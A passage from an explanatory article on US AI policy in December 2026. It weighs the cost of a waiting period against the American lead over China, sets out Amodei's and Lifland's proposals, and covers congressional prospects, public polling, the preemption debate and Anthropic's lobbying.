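How much this counts against a measure depends on the length of the delay. By Lifland's estimate, a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. That would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead:

2 ÷ 12 ≈ 17%

2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

The lead is therefore large enough for a waiting period but not for a pause of several years. Reporting and audits would use up hardly any of it.

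Amodei wants Congress to protect the US lead over China by tightening controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocking Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and improving security against theft (The National). Security matters whatever one thinks of China, since a slowdown achieves little if someone can steal the model. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is safer than Amodei suggests, because Chinese companies might catch up without being able to advance much further themselves.

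Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same American lead over China. He believes safety needs many years and the lead is only months, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research to show China that America is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

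Export controls and a joint slowdown may be hard to combine. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Each government would also have to know that the other had slowed down. Anthropic said earlier in the year that a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed, as Scientific American reported.

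### Congress in December 2026

As of early December, Congress had passed none of these measures. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but President Trump can veto their bills and has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Several proposals are circulating, some with bipartisan support. According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), the leading ideas are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also want to require companies to keep a working off switch. Most of these proposals belong to the first two steps.

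The public seems ready for more regulation. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll result doesn't measure support for any particular law, and some respondents were probably thinking about jobs rather than an AI takeover. But a politician who votes for a waiting period would be slowing down something most voters think is moving too fast.

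The main unsettled question is whether a federal law should replace state laws (preemption). In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the attempt failed. Amodei opposed the idea as "too blunt" because there was no federal law to replace the state rules (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He now wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have obeyed every rule.

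Anthropic's lobbying conflicts with Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill the company has promoted is an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe were imminent. That power would be nearly useless against loss of control, because officials would have to wait for a clear warning that may come too late. Bullock agrees with much of the essay and says Congress could easily test whether Amodei means it by writing his five principles into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

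Companies would rather follow one national law than many state ones, so supporters of regulation could offer them this in exchange for stronger federal duties. But California, New York and Illinois have already created what amounts to a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). A federal law that required only disclosure and overrode Illinois's audits would leave the companies with less oversight than they will face in 2028 if Congress does nothing.
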